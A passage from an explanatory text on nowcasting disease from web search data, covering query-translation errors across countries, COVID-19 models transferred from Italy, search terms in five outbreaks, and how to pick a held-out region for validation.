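Some of the largest errors came from pairs that look sensible at first. Zou and colleagues examined the ten weeks with the largest errors in each country. In France, they had matched "24 hour flu" with "grippe intestinale", a name for a stomach infection, and this pair supplied an average of 13% of the estimate. They had also matched "child fever" with "fièvre adulte" (adult fever). In Spain, a query about a children's cold medicine was paired with the Spanish for "flu treatment" and supplied 21% of the estimate. Mistakes occurred even when the two countries shared a language, as in Australia, where "child temperature" was paired with "warmer".

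Direct translation did even worse, partly because it produced phrases that were not valid search queries. Researchers still use it. *The relationship between Google search interest for pulmonary symptoms and COVID-19 cases* used symptom terms that were chosen in Turkish and then translated for Italy, Spain, France and the United Kingdom. Even a correct translation can differ from what patients type, as the formal Chinese word for flu did in Guangdong.

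Analysts can avoid translating queries by starting from material in the local language. *A general method for estimating the prevalence of influenza-like-symptoms with Wikipedia data* estimated flu levels in several European countries from different language editions of Wikipedia, using two automated methods to find the relevant pages. An analyst could do something similar with searches by asking native speakers for seed terms and collecting related queries in each country.

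People don't always search in the official language. Romero-Alvarez and colleagues cite earlier work on dengue in Singapore, where English terms did better than Malay or Tamil ones. If different groups search in different languages, the choice of language also affects which groups' illness is measured.

### COVID-19 models from Italy

Italy had Europe's first major COVID-19 outbreak, so researchers could train a model there and transfer it to countries at an earlier stage of their epidemics. In the 2021 version of their COVID-19 study, Lampos and colleagues trained models on Italian cases and applied them to the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, France, Greece and South Africa.

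They began with 54 Italian queries about symptoms. Where possible, they matched each one to local queries about the same symptom instead of using word embeddings, and chose the local query whose search volume had the highest correlation with the Italian one. Before comparing the series, they shifted them by up to 45 days to line up the two epidemics. They fitted 100,000 versions of Elastic Net with different penalties, dropped those that used fewer than 3 or more than 49 queries, and averaged the rest. They repeated this every day from 17 February to 24 May 2020.

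In five of the seven countries, all but Australia and South Africa, the estimates peaked about two to three weeks before confirmed cases did. For England, the transferred estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of positive tests in the family doctors' swab scheme. The correlation was 0.86 for the team's other model, which weighted symptoms by how common they were among patients and discounted the effect of news. Learning the weights from Italian cases therefore seems to have helped.

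But the comparison covers one wave in one country, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. Lampos and colleagues also standardized the transferred estimates before comparing them with each country's cases, because the raw numbers reflected how Italy tested for and reported cases. The comparison could therefore test the timing and shape of the estimated wave, but not whether the model would have estimated the right number of cases.

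The outbreak in Italy was also world news, so it could have prompted healthy people elsewhere to search for the same symptoms. Lampos and colleagues used a Granger causality test to check whether the Italian outbreak drove searches in the other countries, and found no such effect for more than 70% of the terms. Searches for the remaining terms may have followed the news.

### Plain disease words in five outbreaks

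Aiken and colleagues did not transfer terms or weights. Their common-sense terms for each outbreak were the name of the disease and, in some countries, a few obvious phrases. In Angola they used "yellow fever" and the Portuguese "febre amarela". In Madagascar they used five terms, including "peste" and "peste pulmonaire", French for plague and pneumonic plague. For Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, they used only "ebola", because too few people had searched for the French phrase for hemorrhagic fever.

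They fitted the weights locally as each outbreak progressed and tested the models in two ways. One test used final case counts and assumed a two-week delay. The other used official reports as first released and estimated cases for the first week for which a report had no figure. In the table, "past count" is a regression on the latest available count. The first pair of columns gives the RMSE and the second pair the mean absolute error, both in cases per week (per day for plague).

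| Outbreak | Terms | Final counts: past count | Final counts: with searches | Released reports: past count | Released reports: with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever, Angola, 2016 | 2 | 62.7 | 20.4 | 31.0 | 18.5 |
| Zika, Colombia, 2015–16 | 8 | 1,177 | 823 | 1,089 | 584 |
| Ebola, DR Congo, 2018 | 1 | 28.1 | 27.4 | 18.1 | 19.5 |
| Plague, Madagascar, 2017 | 5 | 11.7 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
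| Cholera, Yemen, 2016–17 | 1 | 9,157 | 8,497 | 4,740 | 4,740 |

Searches clearly helped in Angola and Colombia. In Angola, a model using only searches did better than the combined one, with errors of 17.6 and 13.4. But the regression on the past count was a weak baseline there. Its RMSE rose from 17.6 with a one-week delay to 62.7 with a two-week delay, which suggests that it was unstable with so few weeks of data. Repeating the last count requires no fitting and might have been harder to beat.

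In Madagascar, searches helped only in the test that used reports as they were released. The report of 16 October 2017 appeared to show a steep fall in plague cases because many recent cases had not yet been counted. The search-only model did not show this fall, and the final figures confirmed that there hadn't been one.

Searches added little or nothing for Ebola and cholera. With final Ebola counts, searches alone had an RMSE of 18.1, compared with 28.1 for the past count, but this advantage disappeared with the reports available at the time. In Yemen, adding searches to the released reports did not change the error, presumably because lasso gave the word "cholera" no weight. Searches alone were off by about 16,000 cases a week there.

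Aiken and colleagues suspect that news coverage was partly to blame. In both countries, searches spiked early in the outbreak, along with news reports and well before cases peaked. Aiken and colleagues saw no early spikes in the other three outbreaks, though they judged this by comparing graphs. They also point to violence and unrest, which can quickly change the course of an outbreak, and to low internet access. In a poor country, most searches may come from the capital while most cases occur in rural areas. Each outbreak involved a different disease in a different country, so the results can't show which of these problems mattered most.

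### Which region should an analyst hold out?

To test a list of terms, an analyst should hold out a region where the disease rises and falls at different times than in the home regions. If chance matches between searches and disease there are unrelated to those at home, then by the formula above, that one region would add nearly as much evidence as nine home regions correlated at 0.8.

Australia is a good place to test a flu model built in the United States. Its flu season falls in the middle of the year, when searches for spring training or spring break should be low. Most Australians also search in English, so if the model fails, translation is less likely to be the cause.

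Testing in Australia would miss some queries that match flu only because both are seasonal. Searches for "heating oil", for example, follow cold weather, so they will peak in the Australian winter too. A tropical country, where flu is less tied to winter, would be a better test of those queries. Singapore might work, since many people there search in English.

The analyst should settle the list of search terms before looking at the held-out region, then run both the unchanged model and a version with refitted weights. The analyst should refit the weights on the region's earlier seasons, use them to predict its later ones, and compare both versions with the persistence baseline. If only the unchanged model fails, the terms are probably sound and the scale is wrong. If both fail in a country with good internet access and reliable case counts, the terms may have matched flu in the original region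 by coincidence. The same failure in Roraima would be much weaker evidence of coincidence, because even good terms might fail there.

Even distant regions share worldwide news. In the spring of 2009, people in both hemispheres were reading about swine flu, so a query whose volume followed the news coverage could appear to track the disease in both. The held-out data from the second region should therefore include several ordinary flu seasons as well as any pandemic. If the analyst then changes the query list to improve the results in that region, the next test needs a new region.
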